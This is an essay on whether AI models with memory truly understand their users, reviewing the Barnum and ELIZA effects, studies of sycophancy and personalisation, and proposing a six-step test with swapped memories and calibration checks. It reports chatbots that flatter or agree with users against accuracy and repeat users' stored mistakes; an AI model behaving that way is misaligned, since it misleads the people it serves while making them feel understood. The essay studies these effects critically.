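In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the American psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving a personality test to 39 students in his introductory class. A week later, he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from an astrology book he found on a newsstand. The students, who didn't know this, rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was about 4.3. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet. Every student raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing.

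One of the statements was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of the 39 students marked as true. They were probably right, but the statement is also true of nearly everyone else, so it doesn't distinguish one person from another. Forer thought people recognise such traits in themselves but don't notice them in others. Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

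A high rating is therefore very weak evidence of insight. Suppose a description is equally likely to be Forer's stock sketch or the work of someone who really knows the person, and that everybody would give the real one at least a 4. In Forer's class, 34 of the 39 students (87 percent) gave the stock sketch at least a 4. If the person rates the description that highly, the chance that it is the real one is

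$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.87} = 53\%$$

The rating has raised the probability by only three percentage points.

In October 2024, many ChatGPT users unwittingly tried something similar by asking it to tell them one thing about themselves that they might not know. Willison describes his result in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024). ChatGPT praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and his instinct for making robust and resourceful tools. He then checked what it had stored and found a few notes, which recorded that he programmed in Python on a Mac, spoke and consulted about software, was setting up a test site and had some open-source projects. ChatGPT had no other information about his past conversations at the time. Most programmers with a few public projects would probably accept the same compliment.

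Unlike Forer's sketch, Willison's portrait mentioned two of his actual projects. Correct details like these can make a vague interpretation more convincing. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor, describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash. It asked whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. ChatGPT also made him a picture that summed up his year, with a stethoscope, a laptop, a mug of peppermint tea and a hang drum, a steel instrument played by hand. Few people's lives contain all of these, so the Barnum effect can't explain why he recognised himself. The picture was good evidence of recall, but it didn't show which of these things mattered most to him, or why. He was bothered to find that he had accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict on him.

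Forer noticed that a few correct statements could similarly lead to general trust. His most sceptical student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test that had supposedly produced it 4.

### What Weizenbaum saw

People can also feel understood by a program that offers no description of them. ELIZA, a keyword-matching program that played a psychiatrist, mostly turned its users' words into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Other people insisted that it had really understood them, even after he explained how it worked.

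Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient says that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes she has some purpose in asking, not that she has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and so credited it with more understanding than it had. The tendency to do this with computer programs is now known as the ELIZA effect.

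A modern language model can follow a story about a boat ride far better than ELIZA could, so a user who feels understood by the model may be responding to a real ability. But the user would probably feel understood even if the model lacked that ability. Weizenbaum's secretary also shows that knowing how a program works doesn't necessarily prevent the feeling.

### The same words from a person or a machine

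In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tried to separate the effect of a message from the effect of knowing who wrote it. They gave people replies written by an AI or a human, and varied what they said about the source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the replies were labelled truthfully, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by either.

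Other researchers have since found the same effect of labels. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers labelled the replies at random as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but the more they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit a reply, the lower they rated it. The paper also reports that people tend to choose empathy from a human even though they rate the AI's higher.

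*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) found that the AI's advantage in quality also held against professionals. The evaluators had not written the original messages, so they could judge whether a reply sounded compassionate but were in a poor position to judge whether it reflected an understanding of the person who received it.

It may be reasonable to care about the label. A kind message from a person shows that they gave us their time and attention, and Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to truly feel or care. This difference would matter a great deal on Benton's account of knowing someone personally. But changing the label doesn't change how well the words fit the recipient's situation. If a reply makes Ruth feel heard, but less so after she learns where it came from, her feeling depends partly on something other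 than how well the reply shows an understanding of her.

### Whether memory makes people feel known

Companies present memory as the feature that lets an assistant know its user, so we might expect users to feel better known by an assistant that has it. The best test so far is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions: one kept nothing from day to day, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long survey that the person had completed beforehand.

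At the end, participants rated four statements, including "The AI assistant seemed to know me well". Combined scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with memory than without it, and 0.79 higher with the survey. So participants noticed the personalisation, but they felt no closer to the chatbot (average ratings were 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without it, on a seven-point scale) and found it no more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days at much the same rate in every group, including the one whose chatbot started afresh each day.

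Even the 0.67 is hard to interpret, because another of the four statements was that the assistant seemed to have information about the person's preferences. A participant could agree strongly with this while doubting that it knew them well. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) also uses a single score for perceived memory, which combines questionnaire answers about whether the AI remembers past conversations and whether it "understands me". Researchers therefore can't use that score to find out whether being remembered makes people feel understood.

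Other experiments also found limited effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a chatbot could see earlier chats. Akbulut and colleagues report that this didn't make the chatbot more appealing or improve users' social and emotional health, but did make users more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) presented a chatbot either as familiar with the user or as a stranger each time. The difference in how much people wanted to keep using it was not statistically significant.

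In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked more precisely whether the chatbot had understood the person's situation accurately. For four weeks, 60 adults talked about stress with one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions remembered earlier conversations, but one also had sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring the participants wore. In the group with the ring, 62.1 percent agreed that the chatbot had understood them accurately, compared with 39.3 percent in the other. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small study, and the researchers did not assign people at random. Some had responded to a flyer that advertised the ring, so they may have been keener on it from the start. The two groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about equally.

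A chatbot that has data about someone's body can also be wrong about them. Nearly half of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or the tracking, and one participant complained that the chatbot said he had slept badly when he had slept well.

Users may also feel at ease with a memory whose contents they have never seen. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who thought its memory was good for building a relationship. Most were then unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them.

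The strongest evidence that people can feel understood without being remembered is a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants assigned to a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day, and it kept nothing between conversations. People who talked to a neutral version felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by. Those whose chatbot had instructions to agree with them felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster.

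### Agreement feels like understanding

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues studied one form of it, actively affirming a person's views and reasoning. They compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and, in some experiments, with one that challenged the user. The chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style.

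After a single conversation, people rated the agreeable chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support, which included feeling understood and cared for. Its ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were not significantly higher. In another experiment, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6 percent. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

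None of the three had any private knowledge of the user, and they differed only in how they responded to the user's views. The agreeable version is therefore unlikely to have understood people better, but it made them feel that it had. Similarly, people who complain to a friend about a colleague feel understood if the friend says "You're completely right" and unheard if the friend asks "Could she have meant it differently?", though asking that question may take a better grasp of the story.

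People accept agreement only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants could tell supportive replies from fawning ones, and they trusted the AI less when it became too agreeable. Mild flattery is probably harder to detect.

### How a memory changes what the assistant agrees with

A chatbot can be agreeable without knowing anything about its user, but memory gives it more of the user's views to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025), studied this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and measured how readily each model told users they had done nothing wrong and, separately,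 how closely it mirrored their political views.

To measure agreement, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. A model's reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user might have done something wrong. The models answered with no information about the user, with the user's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no information, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had some.

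| Model | No information | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have made the models more agreeable. Knowledge of the user seems to have mattered little. Some models became more agreeable even when the researchers gave them unrelated conversations with no personal details, by as much as 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it took that student's side.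 GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, resisted the effect, so it isn't inevitable. Jain's group built the profiles themselves, so commercial memory systems may behave differently.

Mirroring, by contrast, depended on whether the model had worked out the student's politics. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration and taxes. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how similar each explanation was to their own political views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But explanations for students who said the model had described their views very accurately scored between a quarter and half a point higher than those for students whose views it had not tried to infer.

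This makes sense, because mirroring requires a fairly accurate user model and agreement doesn't. A model can tell anyone that they did nothing wrong, but to present immigration as a particular conservative sees it, the model first has to identify her as a conservative. If it misidentifies her as a liberal, its explanation will move further from her views, and mistakes like this can cancel out the successes in an average.

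One weakness of this result is that the same students rated both the accuracy of the model's description and the similarity of its explanations, so students who rate everything generously would make the two look more closely linked. Forer would also have objected to asking people whether a paragraph about them was accurate. The students judged descriptions of their personality to be accurate more often than descriptions of their politics, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the conversations revealed more about personality. Another possible explanation is the Barnum effect, since a paragraph about how someone handles conflict can be vague enough to fit almost anybody, while a paragraph that calls a liberal "conservative" is clearly wrong.

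An assistant can also repeat a user's factual mistakes. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and who later asks neutrally whether it is. In ordinary sycophancy, the model goes along with an opinion the user states. Here the opinion comes from the memory store, and the user may have forgotten expressing it.

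On factual questions of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 percent correctly with no memory, but between 56.3 and 63.4 percent with seven memory systems. Without memory, 18.7 percent of its answers matched the misleading memory anyway, because the model makes some of the same mistakes unaided. With memory, that share rose to between 32 and 43 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1 percent correct to between 26 and 36 percent.

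Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Telling DeepSeek to use memories only when appropriate helped considerably when a memory conflicted with the evidence and the model had the full history. But the same instruction made it 13 to 21 points worse at personal recommendations that should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

Xiang and colleagues didn't measure how users felt about these answers. But a user who hears their own belief months later, from what seems to be an independent source, has some reason to feel well informed and well understood, even though the assistant may just be repeating the user's mistake.

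### What a satisfied user can tell us

A more accurate user model would not remove the difficulty, because an assistant can use the same knowledge to flatter someone or to help them. Suppose Ruth's assistant has inferred from her email that she sees herself as thorough but stays late because of her manager's bad review. It could tell her that very few people care so much about getting things right, or it could ask whether the review is still on her mind. The first reply would probably please her more, but the second might do her more good. An assistant that had only her own account of herself could also have written the first, so her satisfaction can't show which of these assistants she has.

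But feeling understood may be valuable in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people who feel understood by others also tend to view themselves and their relationships more positively. Just telling someone about one's feelings also seems to help. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people benefited from doing this for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said its validation had improved their mental health, although others found its praise meaningless once they realised it would validate anything. Even Willison conceded that his horoscope might be useful, since a couple of sentences attached to a star sign can prompt people to think about themselves.

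These benefits may be smaller when the feeling comes from flattery. After three weeks, people who used the agreeable chatbot felt no more understood by the other people in their lives than those who used the neutral one, and were no more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Feeling understood can also be good for someone even when the feeling is mistaken, so the benefits are a reason to value the feeling but not to treat it as evidence that the assistant understands them.

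The user's opinion does count as evidence in another way. Ruth knows things about herself that no outside tester can look up, such as what she was thinking when she decided to stay on Tuesday night, so any judgement of an account of her reasons should include asking her. It is better to ask about specific statements than about the account as a whole. Forer's students were easily fooled about the sketch as a whole, but they were more discerning about its parts. Only 12 of the 39 accepted the statement that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", and Forer concluded that people's overall verdicts are more misleading than their judgements of specific statements.

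One of the people with a ring gave this kind of evidence. The chatbot had linked a rise in activity to stress, and the participant explained that the cause was travel. A researcher who had only the ring's data could not have made that correction. Ruth can give the same kind of evidence if the assistant says something specific enough to be wrong, such as that she stayed on Tuesday because of the review. Her answers would be more informative if some of the statements came from another user's memories and she didn't know which.

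## How to test a claim that an assistant understands its user

A swapped-memory control gives an assistant another user's memories to check whether its statements about a user are specific to that user. Suppose a tester shows Ruth, the user who works until ten, twenty statements in random order, all presented as being about her. An assistant wrote ten of them from her memories and ten from a stranger's. If she accepts nine of the ten based on her memories and eight of the ten based on the stranger's, the assistant has told her very little that is specific to her. This control is one part of a six-step test that anyone with enough willing users could run.

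### Step one: choose a claim that could turn out to be false

The claim "Our assistant understands you" is too vague to test, because no result could count against it. Before collecting data, the tester should replace it with one of the five claims and write down what results would refute that claim.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answers about what the user has said, and about things that never came up | No better than the same model without memories, or invented answers |
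| Individual prediction | Choices the assistant has not seen | No better than predictions from demographics |
| Apt use | Pairs of requests, where a stored fact should affect only one | The fact changes both answers, or neither |
| Grasp of reasons | Predictions before and after one of the user's reasons changes | No change, or as much change when something irrelevant differs |
| Interpersonal knowledge | No suitable score exists | None |

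Writing down what a test will measure before running it stops a company from testing prediction, finding nothing, and reporting that users were pleased. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations of personalised agents should consider user satisfaction as well as correct answers. Satisfaction is a sensible measure of a product, but people also feel understood by a chatbot that merely agrees with them.

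The claim should also specify the size of the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. For individual prediction, a company might commit to closing at least a quarter of the gap between the demographic baseline and the users' own consistency.

### Step two: change the memories and keep everything else the same

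The same model answers the same questions about each user under four conditions: with the user's own memories, no memories, only the user's demographic traits, and another user's memories. Each of the last three conditions rules out a rival explanation for a good score.

The condition with no memories shows how well the model can predict Ruth's answers from general knowledge. Most people prefer a direct train to one with two changes, so a model can predict that Ruth does without knowing anything about her. The demographic condition shows how much the model can infer from the type of person she is. The swapped memories show whether a stranger's history helps as much as Ruth's. A stranger's history might improve the answers by giving the model examples of how people respond to such questions, and if it helps as much as Ruth's does, the benefit didn't come from knowing Ruth. *From Preference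 Data to Personalization* (2026) used much the same design to study sycophancy, putting 3,298 test questions to models with a matching user profile, a mismatched one or none.

However, choosing the other user at random makes the test too easy. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort news articles into 15 categories, giving it six earlier articles from the same user's history. They then replaced the history.

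| History supplied | Correct |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a system trained to use histories | 74.5% |
| None, in a system trained without them | 77.1% |

The system scored about ten points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, but only 2.3 points higher than a system that had never used histories. The ten-point gap therefore overstates personalisation, because most of it came from the harm done by the wrong history rather than the benefit of the right one. Topic also explained much of the gap. Supplying only the categories of the six articles, without their text, reproduced 86 percent of it. For users whose data had played no part in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a margin of error from −1.1 to 2.2.

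A tester should therefore take the swapped memories from someone as much like Ruth as possible. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, do this one record at a time. They replace a record with one from another user that matches it in task, subject, length and, where possible, date, but they don't match what the person did. In simplified form, they then calculate

$$\text{personal value} = \text{gain from the user's record} - \text{average gain from the matched records}$$

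If Ruth's store contains a note that she refused a Sunday call during an audit, the replacement might be a note that another accountant took a Sunday call during an audit. Both notes are about an accountant, a Sunday call and an audit, but only the first contains Ruth's decision.

The table shows that removing the history from a system trained to rely on it exaggerates the history's value (4.8 points instead of 2.3), so the version without memories should be one that works properly without them. If the tester borrows other people's memories, those people must consent, and the tester should remove names and other identifying details before using them.

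### Step three: score choices the assistant cannot have seen

A correct prediction means little if the answer is already in the memory store, so Ruth should write down what she would choose in about twenty situations and keep the list from the assistant. She might record whether she would accept a promotion that meant moving to Leeds, or which of three holidays she would book. Choices she makes anyway over the following month are a better test, since people don't always do what they say they would. In the experiment with two-hour interviews, the transcripts helped models predict people's stated attitudes but not how generously they shared real money.

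The assistant has to record its predictions before the user chooses, and the user shouldn't see them until afterwards. Otherwise a prediction can influence the choice. For example, if an assistant predicts that Ruth will eat at her usual restaurant and books a table there, the prediction will be right because of the booking.

Ruth answers the written questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent her answers are. The tester should also leave out questions that nearly everyone like her answers the same way, such as the one about Sunday calls. The tester has to do this before anyone sees the assistant's results.

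### Step four: change one of the user's circumstances

To test whether the assistant understands Ruth's reasons, the tester asks it what she would do if one specific circumstance were different, and separately asks Ruth the same question. For example, would she still stay until ten if the audit ended tomorrow, her manager left, the office moved to a nicer building, or the trains ran faster?

Suppose Ruth says that she would go home earlier in the first two cases but not in the other two. An assistant that predicts she would go home earlier in all four cases gets two right, and so does one that predicts no change in any case. The tester should report how often the assistant changes its prediction when the new detail matters to the user and, separately, how often it does so when the detail doesn't matter.

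This step also needs the other conditions from step two. Most people would go home earlier once an audit was over, so the demographic version will probably answer the audit question correctly without understanding Ruth. The question about her manager is a better test, because few accountants stay late out of fear of a bad review.

Ruth's own answers can be wrong. She may sincerely believe that the audit keeps her at work and then still be at her desk in April, after the audit has ended. If one of the circumstances actually changes during the test, what she does should count for more than what she said she would do.

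### Step five: correct one stored fact

The tester next changes the memory store instead of the question. Suppose the assistant still lists Ruth as a nurse because of the letter she drafted for a friend, and she tells it about the mistake. Without mentioning her job again, the tester asks questions that the mistake would have affected, such as which shoes to buy for work or when to book a weekly class. If the assistant now describes her as an accountant but still recommends shoes for long shifts on a ward, it has updated her job title but not what it inferred from the old one. Answers that don't depend on her job should stay the same, as in the test with the lost job.

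The overall score may hardly change during this step. When Romanova and colleagues replaced one or two of the six articles in a history with another user's, accuracy changed by at most 0.52 points. A single wrong fact could similarly spoil the few answers that depend on it while barely affecting the average, so the tester has to check those particular answers. Repeating the questions some days later is also useful, because a system that rebuilds its memory from past conversations could find the nurse's letter again.

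### Step six: compare confidence with accuracy

For each prediction, the assistant should state how likely it is to be right. If it gives a probability of 90 percent to a hundred predictions, about ninety of them should be correct. To measure this, the tester sorts the predictions into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

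where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. An error of zero is not enough by itself. An assistant that is right 78 percent of the time could achieve it by stating 78 percent for everything, which wouldn't help Ruth decide when to trust it. Its more confident predictions also have to be right more often.

Some of the questions should be about things the store contains no evidence on. The assistant should respond to these by asking Ruth or declining to guess, and the scoring should discourage guessing. If a correct prediction earns one point, a wrong one loses three and a question or refusal scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the assistant has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

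Current systems seem to need this check. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people reviewed facts that a model had extracted about users from their conversations. Of the facts that left the reviewers unsure, 54 percent were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that a user "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), researchers who tried an assistant that had profiled them from papers they chose complained that the profiles often presented something true of a few papers as true of the person.

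### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company claims that its assistant can make predictions about individual users, and a tester asks each of 50 users 20 questions.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Own memories | 78% |
| Demographics only | 74% |
| No memories | 70% |
| Another user's memories | 69% |
| The users themselves, two weeks later | 85% |

The company could truthfully advertise that its assistant predicts users' choices 78 percent of the time, or that it is 92 percent as accurate as the users are about themselves ($78/85$). Neither figure is much use, since the model is right 70 percent of the time about people it knows nothing about. Memory adds eight points to that, but a short list of demographic traits adds four. The part of the score that belongs to these particular users is the rest:

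$$\frac{78 - 74}{85 - 74} = \frac{4}{11} = 36\%$$

So the assistant has learned something about its users as individuals, and has closed about a third of the gap between knowing their type and matching their own consistency. In the digital-twin studies, the share of the gap closed ranged from very little to about two-thirds, depending on the questions and the data.

Subtracting the 69 percent for swapped memories, as the company might prefer, would overstate the gain from memory. It gives nine points, but part of that is harm from using a stranger's memories, which did slightly worse than no memories, as in the experiment with news articles. The swapped score instead helps show that the assistant responds to what its memories contain and doesn't simply do better with more text in the prompt. If the tester repeated the swap with closely matched users and the score rose to 77 percent, only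 one point of the gain would depend on having Ruth's memories rather than those of somebody very like her.

### Whether four points is more than noise

Another 50 users would have given slightly different numbers, so the tester has to ask whether the true gain could be zero. The 1,000 answers are what statisticians call clustered: answers about the same user tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent answers would. If the assistant has wrongly concluded that Ruth is timid, it will probably get several of the 20 answers about her wrong, and if it has understood something important about her, it will get several right.

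*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends allowing for clusters and comparing two systems question by question instead of comparing their averages, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formulas. When every user answers the same number of questions, a simple version is enough. For each user $u$, the tester subtracts the percentage correct with demographics from the percentage correct with memories, which gives a difference $d_u$. With $U$ users, the average gain and its standard error are

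$$\bar d = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} d_u, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{U(U-1)}\sum_{u}\left(d_u - \bar d\right)^2}$$

The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary from one sample of users to another. The true gain probably lies within about two standard errors of the average.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, memory fixed 130 that the demographic version got wrong and spoiled 90 that it got right. The net gain is 40 answers, or four points. If the tester treated all the answers as independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the gain would lie between about 1 and 7 points, so it would seem real. But suppose the gain varied a lot between users, with some gaining 25 points and others losing 15, and the standard deviation of $d_u$ was 20 points. The standard error is then $20/\sqrt{50} = 2.8$ points, and the range runs from −1.7 to 9.7. That range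 includes zero, so the memories may have had no effect.

Asking more questions would not help much. Even with a thousand questions each, 50 users with these differences would leave a range from about −1 to 9, because the main uncertainty is about which users happened to take part. Recruiting 200 users would narrow the range to between 1.2 and 6.8, which excludes zero, so the company would have shown that its memories help. But that range is 11 to 62 percent of the 11-point gap, so the company would not have shown that its memories close a quarter of the gap. If the true gain were four points, showing that would take about a thousand users.

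Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. According to *evalci* (2026), the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported. An easy extra check is to repeat the condition with the user's own memories. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and if it is close to four points, the tester should treat the result as weak evidence.

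### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Good statistics can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles that present benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if construct validity is low. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the ability the benchmark is named after.

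A test described as measuring understanding may measure something narrower. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for a model's "understanding of persona". Liu, Zhu and colleagues say earlier tests amounted to finding one stated preference among unrelated conversation. Theirs is harder because preferences emerge gradually over many sessions and the model has to combine them. But the persona consists of preferences and past events, so a model could do very well by knowing that a user likes small technology meetings, without knowing whether crowds frighten him or bore him. A high score would therefore be evidence that the model recalls facts about the user, and perhaps uses them aptly, but not that it grasps his reasons. The benchmark also has only ten users, all synthetic, so the number of questions is a misleading guide to how much evidence it provides.

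*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar kind of test more modestly, as a test of memory. It checks whether a memory system keeps what each of 20 synthetic users will need later, using questions that the system should be able to answer only if it has stored a certain fact. The description is accurate because these questions test recall. The weakness is the data, which only one researcher from the team and one language model checked for realism.

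Tests of personalisation are furthest from measuring what their names claim when a language model grades how personal an answer seems. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, had a model answer 100 prompts twice, the second time with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. They gave it no information about any user. An LLM judge's average rating for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its rating for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. The judge rated generic answers as personal, as Forer's students did with a sketch from an astrology book. Giving the judge a description of a user to check the answers against made the effect much smaller, but the instruction still raised the personalisation score.

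Spohn and colleagues' solution is to make stereotypes useless. Each of their simulated users has a habit of writing, such as enthusiasm, and a taste in answers, such as a liking for persuasive ones. A random draw decides which habit goes with which taste, and whether people with that habit want more of the quality or less of it. In one run, enthusiastic users want persuasive answers, and in another they want to avoid them. If $p_j$ is how much a user wants quality $j$, and $J_j$ is how strongly the judge finds that quality in the answer, then the score is

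$$r = \sum_j p_j J_j$$

Each $p_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so an assistant that ignores the user has an expected score of zero, even if the judge favours persuasive writing. An assistant can do better only by using the user's conversations and the feedback it received about other users during training. The best method Spohn and colleagues tried did better than an unpersonalised model for 1.79 users for every user for whom it did worse. The ratio was 2.88 for a version that was given each user's strongest preference.

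This removes the stereotypes that a model brings to the test, but it doesn't show that the model knows individuals. In the main experiment each user has one of ten habits or its opposite, so the 1,000 test users belong to only twenty types, and users of the same type have the same tastes. A model that learned to sort people into the twenty types would get full marks. Step two would still be needed to test whether an assistant could tell Ruth from other people of her type.

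### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Simulated users are popular because they are cheap, researchers can question them at length, and whoever creates them knows the correct answers about them. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found only two that included studies with real end users.

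*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. Each person or simulator played a customer who needed something from the same AI agent, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of cases with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators made the agent's work easier by giving all the details at the start and remaining pleasant when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. On an overall index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

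The errors run in both directions, so testers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success on the hardest shopping tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Accuracy also varied by dialect. In a weighted average across difficulty levels, the simulations missed the real success rate by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

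Both experiments used short customer-service tasks in which the people were playing parts too, so the figures may not carry over to an assistant that someone has used for a year. But evidence about memory supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues extracted facts about users from real and synthetic conversations, and reviewers judged an additional 22 percent of the facts from real conversations to be problematic. Real people paste in other people's letters and ask about things that don't concern them, whereas someone writing a synthetic conversation usually includes facts for a model to find.

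Testers can measure how far a simulator is from real users before they rely on it. One of the checks in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) looks at who supplies the important information in a conversation. If simulated users supply a share $s$ of it and real users supply a share $h$, the ratio of the two odds is

$$\rho = \frac{s\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-s)}$$

A value of 1 means that simulated and real users supply the same share of the information. If simulated users supply 60 percent and real ones 40 percent, $\rho$ is 2.25, and a test of memory will be too easy because its users volunteer too much. Ma and colleagues' simulated users, for example, had instructions to bring up stories from their past. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, to see whether the main conclusions hold. That seems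 sensible here too, as long as the final claim rests on the results from people.

### Who should grade the answers

Researchers can check a prediction about whether Ruth will take a Sunday call by seeing whether she takes it. Testing apt use or explanations of reasons requires someone to judge whether a remark was welcome or an explanation was right. Researchers usually use an LLM as the judge, and the evidence on how well LLMs do this seems contradictory at first.

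The highest agreement figure comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), in which a judge and human raters preferred the same answer in 97.5 percent of 2,830 pairs. But both had a list of what the user wanted, and the pairs were easy to tell apart. The human raters scored the better answers 0.97 on average and the worse ones 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90 percent of cases. The annotators came from a group of nine graduate students. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports only 59 percent agreement when people had to say which of two conversations would satisfy the user more.

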